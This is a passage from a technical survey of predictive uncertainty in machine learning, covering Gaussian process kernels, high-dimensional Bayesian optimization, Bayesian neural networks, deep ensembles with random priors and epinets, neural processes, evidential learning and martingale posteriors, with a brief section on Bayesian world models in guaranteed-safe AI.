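Modelers rarely know the length scale in advance. They usually choose the kernel's parameters $\theta$ to maximize the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density that the prior gave to the observed outputs. With a prior mean of zero and $C = K + \sigma^2 I$, its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y} \mid X, \theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{y}^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log |C| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

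The first term penalizes a kernel that makes the observed outputs improbable. The second penalizes a kernel so flexible that it makes almost any outputs possible. A modeler with some idea of the right length scale can add the log of a prior on $\theta$, which gives the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate.

Fitting the kernel's parameters weakens the claim of exactness. The formulas for the mean and variance treat the fitted parameters as known, so the error bars leave out the uncertainty about them, which can matter a great deal. At distance 2 from a single observation, the variance is 0.98 with a length scale of 1 but only 0.22 with a length scale of 4. The data also provide evidence about the length scale only in the region they cover. If a patient's readings are smooth for 12 hours, the fitted length scale will be long, and the GP will extend that smoothness to later hours without evidence.

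### Many observations and many inputs

The computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much work. For 100,000 observations, the matrix has ten billion entries and fills 80 gigabytes at double precision. Fitting the parameters means repeating the inversion at every step of the search. Some approximations need less computation, but their updates are not exact.

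GPs also have trouble with high-dimensional inputs. The typical distance between two random points in a unit cube grows with the number of dimensions. Under the squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.5, a typical pair has a correlation of about 0.7 in one dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical distance is 12.9 and the correlation is below $10^{-100}$. Almost every query is then so far from all the data that the GP returns its prior.

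Much of the work on this problem comes from *Bayesian optimization*, which uses a model's predictions and error bars to search for the best input of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) made the length-scale prior grow with the number of dimensions. With this one change, a standard GP clearly outperformed more elaborate methods on several real-world tasks. *BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for such searches, reports that research at first concentrated on problems with fewer than 20 dimensions and now handles more than 1,000. It describes a length-scale prior that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions as arguably the simplest solution so far.

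Fitting the length scale can also fail. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that a poor starting value can make the gradient of the marginal likelihood vanish, which stalls the search for a better length scale. Many modelers fit a separate length scale for each dimension, often with fewer observations than dimensions. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, replaced these with one shared length scale and often got better results. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) goes further and considers linear kernels, the smoothest choice that still allows the function to vary.

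All these repairs assume a simpler function, and that assumption changes the error bars. In 1,000 dimensions, after one observation, the variance at a typical random point is 1.00 if the length scale is 0.5 and 0.15 if it is $\sqrt{1000}$. A successful search does not show that 0.15 is the right variance.

### Where the caution comes from

Whether a GP has wide error bars far from the data depends on its kernel; Bayes' rule does not require them. A GP with the linear kernel $k(x, x') = xx'$ and the same noise reproduces the earlier straight-line example exactly, including the standard deviation of 1.00 at $x = 10$. After a thousand readings at $x = 1$, its standard deviation for the function's value at $x = 10$ is 0.03. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1, the variance there would stay at its prior value however many readings came from $x = 1$.

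*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule one out, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, including at inputs far from the data.

Henning and colleagues challenged a common belief about *Bayesian neural networks*, which put a prior on a network's weights and average the predictions over the posterior. Many researchers expected such networks to recognize unfamiliar inputs because different plausible weights would give different predictions there. Exact inference is impossible for ordinary networks, so the approximation could be what causes a failure. They avoided this problem by studying infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to GPs with a kernel that depends on the architecture.

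In one experiment, the data were 20 points in two clusters on a plane. With a squared-exponential kernel, the posterior standard deviation was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. It did not follow this pattern with the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network using ReLU, a standard activation function that sets negative values to zero. In another experiment, 50 points lay on two concentric rings. The squared-exponential kernel gave high uncertainty in the center and between the rings, but the ReLU networks did not. Networks of ordinary width behaved much like the infinite ones when the researchers sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an accurate but computationally intensive form of MCMC.

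The difference comes from the variance formula. With a squared-exponential kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere, and each observation reduces it only nearby, so the posterior variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data density. The ReLU kernel's prior variance changes with the input, and its covariances do not simply fall with distance.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021), an extended version of this work, argues that good predictions and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 noisy points from a sine wave with a squared-exponential kernel and with a periodic one. The periodic kernel had the higher log marginal likelihood (−23.5 against −27.6) and half the test error (0.014 against 0.029). But its error bars did not widen outside the data, so they could not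 be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Narrow error bars there are correct if the function keeps repeating and badly wrong if it stops just beyond the last observation, and the observations cannot distinguish the two cases.

The squared-exponential kernel's advantage in two dimensions also disappeared when the inputs were images. D'Angelo and Henning trained GPs on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits at a time, then tested whether the posterior standard deviation was higher for other images. For the remaining digits, the best squared-exponential kernel had an AUROC of 0.892, against 0.884 for a one-layer ReLU kernel. For pictures of clothing, the ReLU kernel was slightly ahead, at 0.995 against 0.990. The researchers attribute the lost advantage to the squared-exponential kernel measuring distance pixel by pixel. Some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some ordinary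 test images were, so no length scale could separate them. The ReLU kernel's good scores are also a reason to be cautious about generalizing from its failures in two dimensions.

### When Bayesian averaging harms the prediction

Bayesian averaging can also make the predictions themselves worse. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared an average over networks sampled with HMC to a single network trained to find the MAP weights, which is close to ordinary training. On unmodified test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Bayesian average was more accurate by over five percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it was right 44% of the time, against 69% for the single network. On handwritten digits with added noise, the Bayesian average was right 43% of the time and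 the single network 71%.

The pixels at the edge of the digit images are black (zero) in every training example. Their weights therefore have no effect on the training predictions, so the posterior over these weights is the same as the prior, and HMC draws them at random from it. When noise makes these pixels nonzero at test time, the random weights distort the prediction. Ordinary training pushes the unused weights towards zero, so the pixels have little effect on the prediction. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same problem can occur with any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data.

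Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good model should not be very uncertain about a slightly altered image that is still easy to recognize, though one could object that a Bayesian model ought to be. They also proposed a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. For one network on noisy digits, this prior raised accuracy from 33% to 58%. It did not help when ten pixels revealed the right answer in training but not in the test.

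An accurate posterior can still be useful for detection. Earlier in the same year, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reported that HMC networks trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.853 for a deep ensemble. On corrupted photographs, however, the same HMC networks had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

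### The reply from the GP side

These accuracy losses concern neural networks. According to Izmailov and colleagues, GP regression largely escapes the problem because its posterior mean and its MAP prediction coincide. For example, suppose a linear model has two inputs, the second of which is zero throughout training, and the prior on the second input's weight has mean 0 and variance 1. If the second input is 3 at test time, the mean prediction does not change and the variance rises by 9, which is how one would want the model to respond to an unfamiliar input.

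Recent work also supports specifying a prior through a kernel. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained networks with fixed random functions added to their outputs. These functions act as a prior because training cancels them at the data but can leave differences elsewhere. In a synthetic regression task, the uncertainty collapsed between clusters of data when the random functions came from ReLU networks, as it did for an ordinary ensemble of ten networks. With random functions from an approximation to a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, the uncertainty grew with distance from the data. The researchers recommend this kernel when ordinary distance is a meaningful measure of similarity, which it was not for the digit images.

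The reply is a good argument for choosing the prior deliberately. It also concedes the critics' main point, since Bayesian updating would not have produced the wider error bars without the chosen kernel.

### The same dispute in guaranteed-safe AI

Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI want to prove that an AI system will meet a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Yoshua Bengio's approach uses Bayesian methods to track many plausible models, because an ordinary network often learns only one of several patterns that fit its training data. For example, a network meant to distinguish types of tank may learn to distinguish day from night. A learner that kept both explanations could detect when they give different answers for a new photograph.

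Critics objected that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee this outside the training data. With a prior over neural networks, many networks in the posterior may have learned the same misleading pattern, just as the members of an ensemble may. If a different prior would solve the problem, developers could try to train an ordinary network with a penalty that imitates that prior.

Defenders granted that reliability depends on the prior, and that a Bayesian learner with a neural-network prior should behave much like a very large ensemble. They hoped for other benefits, such as a prior that people can read and change, or guarantees that are easier to prove, but these remain speculative without a concrete algorithm. A more modest defense is to use the world model only for situations its training covered. The rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play, so a position can be new to a chess-playing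 system and still ordinary for a model of the rules.

### A chosen covariance and a prior known through samples

A GP's prior is a formula that can be evaluated directly. A neural process's prior exists only as a collection of training functions, and the network's weights encode an approximation to the predictions that follow from it. With a PFN, people can read the program that generates the functions, but usually have to run it many times to estimate how strongly two outputs are correlated.

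However, a mean and a covariance leave out a lot. In the toy hospital case, the three kinds of patient have slopes of 1, 0 and −1, and a GP with the same mean and covariance uses the kernel $\tfrac{2}{3}xx'$. After a reading of 5.2 at hour 5, the GP's variance for a reading at hour 10 is 4.8, but the correct variance is just over 1. After a reading of 2.5, the patient's value is equally likely to be rising or level, so the correct variance is 26, but the GP's is still 4.8. A neural process trained on enough such patients can learn both variances, because its error bars can depend on the values of the readings.

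A Gaussian process has an advantage over a neural process at inputs that no training curve reached. Its kernel defines a covariance between hour 5 and hour 300 even if nobody has measured a patient for that long, whereas training does not constrain a neural process's error bar at hour 300. The GP's error bar may be just as wrong, but a doctor can calculate it in advance and see which assumption produced it.

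## Measuring disagreement: ensembles of networks

Some prediction problems have neither a family of related functions nor an obvious kernel. A hospital that wants to detect a disease in X-ray images may have one large set of labeled images but no similar tasks on which to train a neural process. Pixel-by-pixel distance is also a poor guide to which images should get similar predictions. The hospital can still train several ordinary networks on the same images and compare their predictions.

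In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) propose ensembles of networks as a general way to get error bars. They contrast ensembles with Bayesian neural networks, which complicate training and can give unreasonable error bars if the modeler picks a prior for convenience. An ensemble doesn't require a stated prior and works with any network, including a CNP or a PFN. It needs little tuning, and its members can train in parallel. They also argue that Bayesian averaging works towards selecting the single best function the prior allows, whereas an ensemble combines several functions, which should help when none of them is right.

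### The procedure

For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance and learns both by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, as a CNP does. The modeler creates $M$ copies with different random initial weights and trains each on all the data, in a different random order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five copies. An optional step also trains each network on slightly altered inputs with unchanged outputs, which smooths the predictions near the data. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' predictive distributions:

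$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

An older technique, called bagging or bootstrapping, trains each member on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and networks usually do better with more data. Random initial weights and random ordering of the data produced enough variety without resampling.

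On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network had an error rate of 22.2%, an ensemble of five had 19.1% and an ensemble of ten had 18.7%. Ensembles trained to classify handwritten digits were also tested on pictures of letters. Larger ensembles made less confident predictions for the letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

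Write $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m^2$ for the mean and variance that member $m$ predicts at a query, and $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means. The variance of the averaged distribution is then

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose three networks predict a blood value of 8, 10 and 15, with variances of 1, 2 and 3. The average prediction is 11. The mean variance is 2, and the variance of the means is $(9 + 1 + 16)/3 = 8.67$, so the total is 10.67. Three networks that all predicted 11 with a variance of 10.67 would give the same total, but all of it would count as aleatoric.

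With so few members, the epistemic term is a rough estimate. If we treat the members as random draws from all the networks that training could produce, the variance among five members is on average only 80% of the variance among all those networks. If the predictions are also normally distributed, individual estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 70% of its value.

For classification, the corresponding split uses entropy:

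$$\underbrace{H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If three networks predict probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a patient will need a transfusion, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The individual predictions have entropies of 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65. The difference, 0.35 bits, is the epistemic part. It would be zero if all three networks had predicted 0.5.

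This epistemic part cannot exceed $\log_2 M$ bits for an ensemble of $M$ members, which is 2.3 bits for five members, whereas the total for 1,000 classes can reach almost 10 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Wimmer and coworkers showing that the measure can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when there are more than two classes.

### The 2019 benchmark and later corrections

Much of the reputation of ensembles comes from a comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They tested ensembles of ten networks against single networks and several approximate Bayesian methods on images, newsgroup posts and advertising clicks. For two of the image data sets, they distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the expected calibration error across these 80 distorted versions. Temperature scaling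 adjusts a trained network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages the results.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
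| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's lead was largest in the upper quartile, where calibration was worst. Networks with twice as many filters did not match the ensemble, so its extra weights alone cannot explain its lead. Most of the improvement came from the first five members.

Ensembles did not perform best on every dataset. A variational Bayesian method did best on shifted handwritten digits, and on the advertising data the ensemble's median calibration error was no better than a single network's (0.100 against 0.097). Every method became less reliable as the shift grew. When Ovadia and colleagues mixed unfamiliar bacteria into a test on DNA sequences, even the best method's predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

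Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still call deep ensembles the gold standard, but note that their advantage shrinks once the individual members are well calibrated. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) found that calibration on distorted ImageNet pictures got worse as they added members. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence, which corrects overconfident networks but makes well-calibrated ones underconfident. Rescaling the ensemble's confidence can correct this.

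### Why the members disagree

The training loss pushes all members of the ensemble to fit the same data, but it has no term for their predictions elsewhere. Away from the data, the members disagree only if their different initial weights lead them to extrapolate differently, which also depends on the architecture and the optimizer. The initialization, architecture and optimizer therefore act as an implicit prior.

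In practice, a network's initial weights often affect which solution it reaches. Gillis and Trappenberg cite experiments by Fort and coworkers in which networks with different initial weights reached separate solutions, with regions of high loss between them. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights need fewer computing resources, but they can lose this variety. In one such design, BatchEnsemble, the members computed almost the same function.

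Disagreement can vanish in the earlier straight-line example, where the only observation is (1, 1). Suppose each member is a line through the origin with a random initial slope. Training on squared error moves every slope to 1, so all the members predict exactly 10 at $x = 10$, where the correct standard deviation is 1.00. Bootstrapping does not help, because every resample contains only that point.

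Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that bootstrapping's only source of uncertainty is the observed data. In their example, an agent has never received a reward. All the members of its ensemble may predict zero reward everywhere, including in places it has never visited, so it has no reason to explore.

Their remedy was to add a fixed random function $p_k$ to each member's network $f_k$. The member predicts $f_k(x) + p_k(x)$, and training changes only $f_k$. Diaz-Bone and colleagues later used the same kind of random function as a prior.

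For the straight lines, $p_k$ is a random slope $a_k$ from the prior, and each member also gets its own noisy copy $\tilde{y}_k$ of the observed output. The member learns an additional slope $w_k$ by minimizing $(\tilde{y}_k - a_k - w_k)^2 + 0.01\,w_k^2$, where 0.01 is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Its total slope is then

$$a_k + w_k = \frac{0.01\,a_k + \tilde{y}_k}{1.01}$$

Across members, this slope has a mean of 0.990 and a variance of 0.0099, exactly as in the Bayesian calculation. Osband and colleagues prove that the match holds for all linear models with a normal prior and normal noise. For neural networks, they offer experiments rather than a proof. In one, an agent had to find the single rewarding sequence of moves among $2^N$ possibilities. Ensembles of 20 networks solved large versions of this problem only when they included random prior functions.

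### Confident between the clusters

Random prior functions help only if they vary enough between the data points. In a regression experiment by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, both an ordinary ensemble and an ensemble with random ReLU networks as prior functions became too confident. The researchers drew a function from a GP on an interval of length 10 and placed 50 training points in each of three narrow clusters. The random ReLU functions were almost straight lines over this interval, so once training had canceled them at the clusters, little of them was left in the gaps.

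The random functions that approximated a GP were sums of cosine waves with random frequencies. They vary throughout the interval, so canceling them at the clusters did not remove them from the gaps.

The researchers then tested the remedy on eight standard regression data sets. They sorted the points by one input and withheld the middle third from training. The AUROC measured how well each method's uncertainty separated familiar points from withheld points with unusually large errors. It averaged 0.844 with the cosine functions, 0.749 with random ReLU networks and 0.734 for the ordinary ensemble. The cosine result uses the best of the length scales they tried, so it may be somewhat too high.

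The cosine functions improved the detection of gaps in the data, but the ordinary ensemble was better at predicting the size of the errors. Its uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.30 with the errors, compared with 0.18 for both alternatives.

Members can also agree confidently on images unlike anything in training. Lu and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of images from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, both single networks and ensembles were more confident about these images than about ordinary test images.

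### What joint predictions reveal

Suppose two patients have identical records, and the three networks from the transfusion example again give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The ensemble's prediction for each patient is 0.5. To find the probability that both patients need a transfusion, we multiply the two patients' probabilities within each network and then average the products over the networks, which gives $(0.81 + 0.25 + 0.01)/3 = 0.36$. If the first patient turns out to need one, the probability for the second rises from 0.50 to 0.71.

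If all three networks had predicted 0.5, the joint probability would be 0.25, and the first outcome would not change the second prediction. The separate predictions are the same in both cases, but the hospital would learn something from seeing an outcome only in the first case, where the networks disagree.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses joint predictions to test whether a model distinguishes ignorance from noise. It proves that a model with a low log loss on single predictions can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a low log loss on joint predictions guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

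Their framework covers any network with an additional random input $z$ that stays the same for all the queries in a joint prediction. Averaging over $z$ gives the joint distribution. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) explains that an ensemble is the special case in which $z$ picks a member at random. The shared variable of a latent neural process plays a similar role. A CNP that predicts each query separately has no such variable and would give 0.25 in both transfusion examples.

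Osband and colleagues designed the *epinet*, an alternative to large ensembles that needs less computation. It is a small network that takes as input $z$ and the internal features of an existing network, and adds a correction to that network's output. One part of the epinet is trained, and another is a fixed random prior function. The large network has to run only once per input, no matter how many values of $z$ are sampled. On ImageNet, a network with an epinet had a lower joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its predictions for individual inputs were about as good as without the epinet.

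Lu and colleagues found that the advantage in joint predictions persisted under shift, both on distorted images and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a standard network misclassified them. But accuracy on ImageNet-A stayed below 10%, and the epinet's confidence separated ImageNet-O from ordinary images only slightly better than chance. The researchers concluded that the model needs a stronger prior that allows for such inputs.

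### Three sources of error bars

The methods differ in what they treat as random, and therefore in what their error bars describe.

| Method | What is random | Data needed | What makes uncertainty grow away from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural process | the function, as a draw from the task distribution | many related tasks, plus a context set for the new one | larger errors at similar queries during training |
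| Gaussian process | the function, as a draw from a stated prior | one data set | the kernel |
| Deep ensemble | the initial weights and the order of the data | one data set | differences in how the trained networks extrapolate |

Changing the optimizer can therefore change an ensemble's error bar for a patient without any new information about that patient. With a Gaussian process, a better optimizer matters only for fitting the kernel's parameters. With a neural process, a better optimizer can bring the predictions closer to the posterior predictive distribution of the training tasks, so the change can be judged against a definite target.

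## Whether a neural process's variance is epistemic uncertainty

In the straight-line example, the context was a single reading of 1 at $x = 1$, and the ideal prediction at $x = 10$ had a mean of 9.90 and a variance of 1.00. Uncertainty about the slope contributes 0.99 of that variance, and noise contributes 0.01. Suppose instead that every training function has the same slope, 0.99, and that every reading has noise with variance 1.00. An ideal CNP trained on this second family makes the same prediction at $x = 10$, but all of the variance comes from noise.

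*Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proves that a normal predictive distribution is compatible with any division of its variance between the function and the noise. Better training does not remove this ambiguity, because the CNP's output is already ideal in both families.

More context does separate the families, and so does a joint prediction. A second reading, taken at $x = 10$, cuts the variance of the next reading there to 0.02 in the first family but leaves it at 1.00 in the second. Without that reading, a joint prediction of two future readings at $x = 10$ gives them a correlation of 0.99 in the first family, because they share the unknown slope, and no correlation in the second.

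The difference matters when deciding where to measure next. Bergna and colleagues point out that a search guided by total variance can keep returning to noisy inputs, where further measurements provide little information about the function.

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the model's inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg call this split a modeling convention rather than a property of the data. If a blood value rises after meals and the records omit meals, a neural process has to treat those rises as noise. If the hospital starts recording meals, the model can learn to predict part of that variation.

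### The latent variable

In a latent neural process, the random vector $z$ that all queries share is the obvious candidate for representing epistemic uncertainty. *Evidential Conditional Neural Processes* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) describes the usual way to split the uncertainty, which treats samples of $z$ like members of an ensemble and takes the variance of their predicted means as the epistemic part.

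Training can teach this split because it scores several queries from the same task jointly. In the first line family, a model that treats two readings at $x = 10$ as independent has a joint log-likelihood that is on average 1.96 nats lower than the exact model's. The model can close this gap by encoding the slope in $z$, but doing so in the second family would not improve its joint log-likelihood.

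The variational objective can weaken this incentive. In Foong and colleagues' experiments, it made the latent variable deterministic. The variance of the means is then zero, so the split labels all the uncertainty as noise.

*Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (Naderiparizi et al., 2020) studies the latent variable $z$ in models that complete an image from a few pixels. A few pixels of a handwritten digit might rule out 1, 5 and 6, and a good model should then produce sharp samples of all the other digits. The entropy of the distribution over $z$ fell as the context grew, and it kept falling for context sets larger than any in training. The architecture does not guarantee this. Well-chosen pixels also reduced the entropy much faster than random ones, so the entropy did not depend only on the number of pixels.

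Given few pixels, the attentive model's sampled images were neither realistic nor varied, although it made the sharpest images from large contexts. The original model's images were more varied but less realistic. Naderiparizi and colleagues got better samples by taking the largest value in each coordinate of the encodings instead of the average, and by allowing the distribution over $z$ to have several peaks.

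They describe measuring calibration in such models as an open problem, and rely on held-out log-likelihood and scores from image classifiers. The training objective also favors a narrow distribution over $z$, because widely varying samples predict the known outputs less well. Falling entropy is therefore weak evidence that the distribution has the right width.

### Evidential neural processes

Pandey and Yu wanted to obtain the split in a single pass, without sampling $z$. At each query, their network outputs four numbers, which describe a distribution over the unknown mean and noise variance of the output (a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution). The first, $\gamma$, is the predicted mean. The numbers $v$ and $\alpha$ act as counts of imaginary observations that support the mean and the variance, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The two kinds of uncertainty are then

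$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{v(\alpha - 1)}$$

Averaging over the unknown mean and variance gives a Student-t distribution, and training maximizes the log-likelihood under it. Because this distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution, the model is less sensitive to outliers in the training tasks, although Pandey and Yu acknowledge that a CNP with a Student-t output could in theory have the same benefit.

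The log-likelihood cannot determine how much of the variance is epistemic. With $\alpha = 3$, the settings $v = 1/99$, $\beta = 0.02$ and $v = 99$, $\beta = 1.98$ give identical Student-t distributions with a variance of 1.00. The epistemic share of that variance is 99% under the first setting and 1% under the second.

Two penalties in the loss must determine how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. One multiplies the size of the error by $v + \alpha + 1/\beta$, which discourages confident mistakes. The other multiplies $v$ by the distance from the query to the nearest context point, so distant queries tend to get a small $v$ and high epistemic uncertainty. But the two line families share the same context, the same query and the same distribution of function values at $x = 10$. Every term of the loss therefore has the same average in both families, and the same four network outputs minimize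 it. An ideally trained evidential CNP would report as much epistemic uncertainty for the known slope as for the unknown one.

The distance penalty is an assumption about the function, much like the choice of a kernel, and may be sensible. But it doesn't account for much of the information in the context. A thousand readings at $x = 1$ in the first family would reduce the correct epistemic variance at $x = 10$ to 0.001, but the penalty on $v$ would stay the same because the nearest reading would be no closer.

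Critics have made a similar objection to evidential learning in general. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show that the losses proposed for it give a learner no incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends the criticism to the kind of regression loss that Pandey and Yu adapted. It argues that the problem arises because the learner predicts a distribution over distributions, while training compares this prediction only with single outputs. It concludes that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) add that the resulting measures are relative, not absolute, so their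 size is hard to interpret.

Some researchers still use evidential losses as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) acknowledges that its loss is lowest when the predicted distribution collapses to a single point. It prevents the collapse by stopping training early and rewarding more spread-out distributions.

### Training on the noiseless function

Researchers can supply the missing information with synthetic tasks, because the program that generates a task computes the function's value before it adds noise. Both the value and the noise variance are therefore available as training targets. Bergna and colleagues used them to train a "decoupled" PFN, which outputs a distribution for the noiseless value and a separate noise variance. Training also scores the combination of the two against the noisy output. At prediction time, the network receives only an ordinary context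 set. An ideal network of this kind would give the noiseless value at $x = 10$ a variance of 0.99 in the first line family and zero in the second.

Bergna and colleagues fine-tuned TabICL and TabPFN in this way and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on the same tasks without the extra targets. In one test, they used the models to guide a search for good settings of other learning algorithms, on eight problems where most evaluations were deliberately noisy. The decoupled TabICL had the best average rank of eight methods, 2.50, against 3.62 for its counterpart. But it beat its counterpart on only five of the eight problems, and the decoupled TabPFN beat its own counterpart on four.

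The gains were tiny in active learning, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose which points to label next. On California housing prices, for example, the decoupled TabICL had a root mean squared error of 0.4772, against 0.4783 for its counterpart. The method helped most when the noise was large compared with the uncertainty about the function.

Hospital records contain no noiseless blood values, so this solution works only for models that learn from synthetic tasks. The split also depends on the noise the program generates. Bergna and colleagues say it is an open question when those assumptions carry over to real tasks.

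### Simulating future readings

The way a trained network's predictions change as context is added contains information that a single prediction lacks. A *martingale posterior* extracts this information by simulation. Each run starts from the original context, samples a reading at the query from the current prediction, adds it to the context, predicts again, and repeats this many times. The simulated readings are then averaged, and the variance of these averages across runs is the epistemic variance.

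In the first line family, the first simulated reading might be 11. With that reading in the context, the next prediction has a mean of 10.99 and a variance of 0.02, so later readings stay close to 11. Another run might start at 9 and stay near 9. The averages of many long runs have a variance of 0.99. In the second family, the simulated readings never change the prediction, and every long run averages 9.90.

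Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, explain why this works. If the predictions are exact, a theorem of Doob's implies that the simulation reproduces the Bayesian posterior for the prior underlying those predictions, without anyone having to write that prior down.

*Martingale Posterior Neural Processes* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to neural processes. Its model generates future data in place of a latent variable, and it outperformed the baselines on various tasks.

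### Why the predictions must cohere

The simulation relies on the *martingale property* of exact Bayesian predictions, which means that the updated predictions, averaged over the possible new readings, equal the current prediction. For example, one simulated reading at $x = 10$ in the first line family reduces the variance there to 0.02. The updated mean has a variance of 0.98 across the possible readings, so the total variance is still 1.00.

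Suppose a network lacks this property and raises its mean by 0.01 whenever the context gains a reading, whatever the reading's value. After 1,000 simulated readings, its mean is 10 units higher, although no new data have arrived. Other faults can make the runs spread too far apart or stay too close together, so that the procedure overestimates or underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

Nagler and Rügamer cite experiments by Falck and coworkers in which transformers departed substantially from the martingale property. Rerunning a transformer after every simulated reading also takes a lot of computation. Nagler and Rügamer therefore use the PFN only for the first prediction. After that, a fixed formula updates the predictive distribution by mixing in a narrow bump around each simulated reading. This formula has the martingale property by construction.

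The repair discards the network's response to new context, which was the reason for simulating. The repaired procedure uses only the PFN's first prediction, the number of context points and the number of input features, so it gives the same answer for both line families. The weights in the mixing formula determine how much of the variance counts as epistemic. With 200 context points, a long simulation and very narrow bumps, the epistemic share of the variance is about 7% for one feature and 89% for ten, however noisy the outputs are.

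Nagler and Rügamer chose the weights to match how slowly general-purpose regression methods learn when there are many features. In their tests on eight real data sets, 90% intervals based on TabPFN for the 90th percentile of the output contained the reference value 89% of the time on average, compared with 73% for intervals from running TabPFN on resampled data. The true percentile was unknown, so the reference value came from another PFN with four times as much data. In simulations, the intervals contained the true value less often when the researchers narrowed the first prediction, so the method also depends on the PFN's original error bars.

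In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) kept TabPFN in every step of the simulation. They argue that the martingale property is sufficient for a meaningful result but not necessary, since it may be enough for each run to converge. They tested this on parameters that summarize a whole data set, not on individual queries. Their intervals had close to the intended coverage, even though TabPFN appeared to violate the martingale property.

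A violation can occur even when the network is not at fault. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp et al., 2026) shows that even exact Bayesian predictions can drift in these simulations if the prior links the features to the rule that generates the labels. Under such a prior, a table with unusually old patients might suggest a hospital with different disease rates. The simulation adds rows whose features the researcher has chosen, and the predictor treats those features as evidence about the task. Kobialka and colleagues found substantial drift in exact calculations that involved no network, and they show that the priors of common PFNs contain such links.

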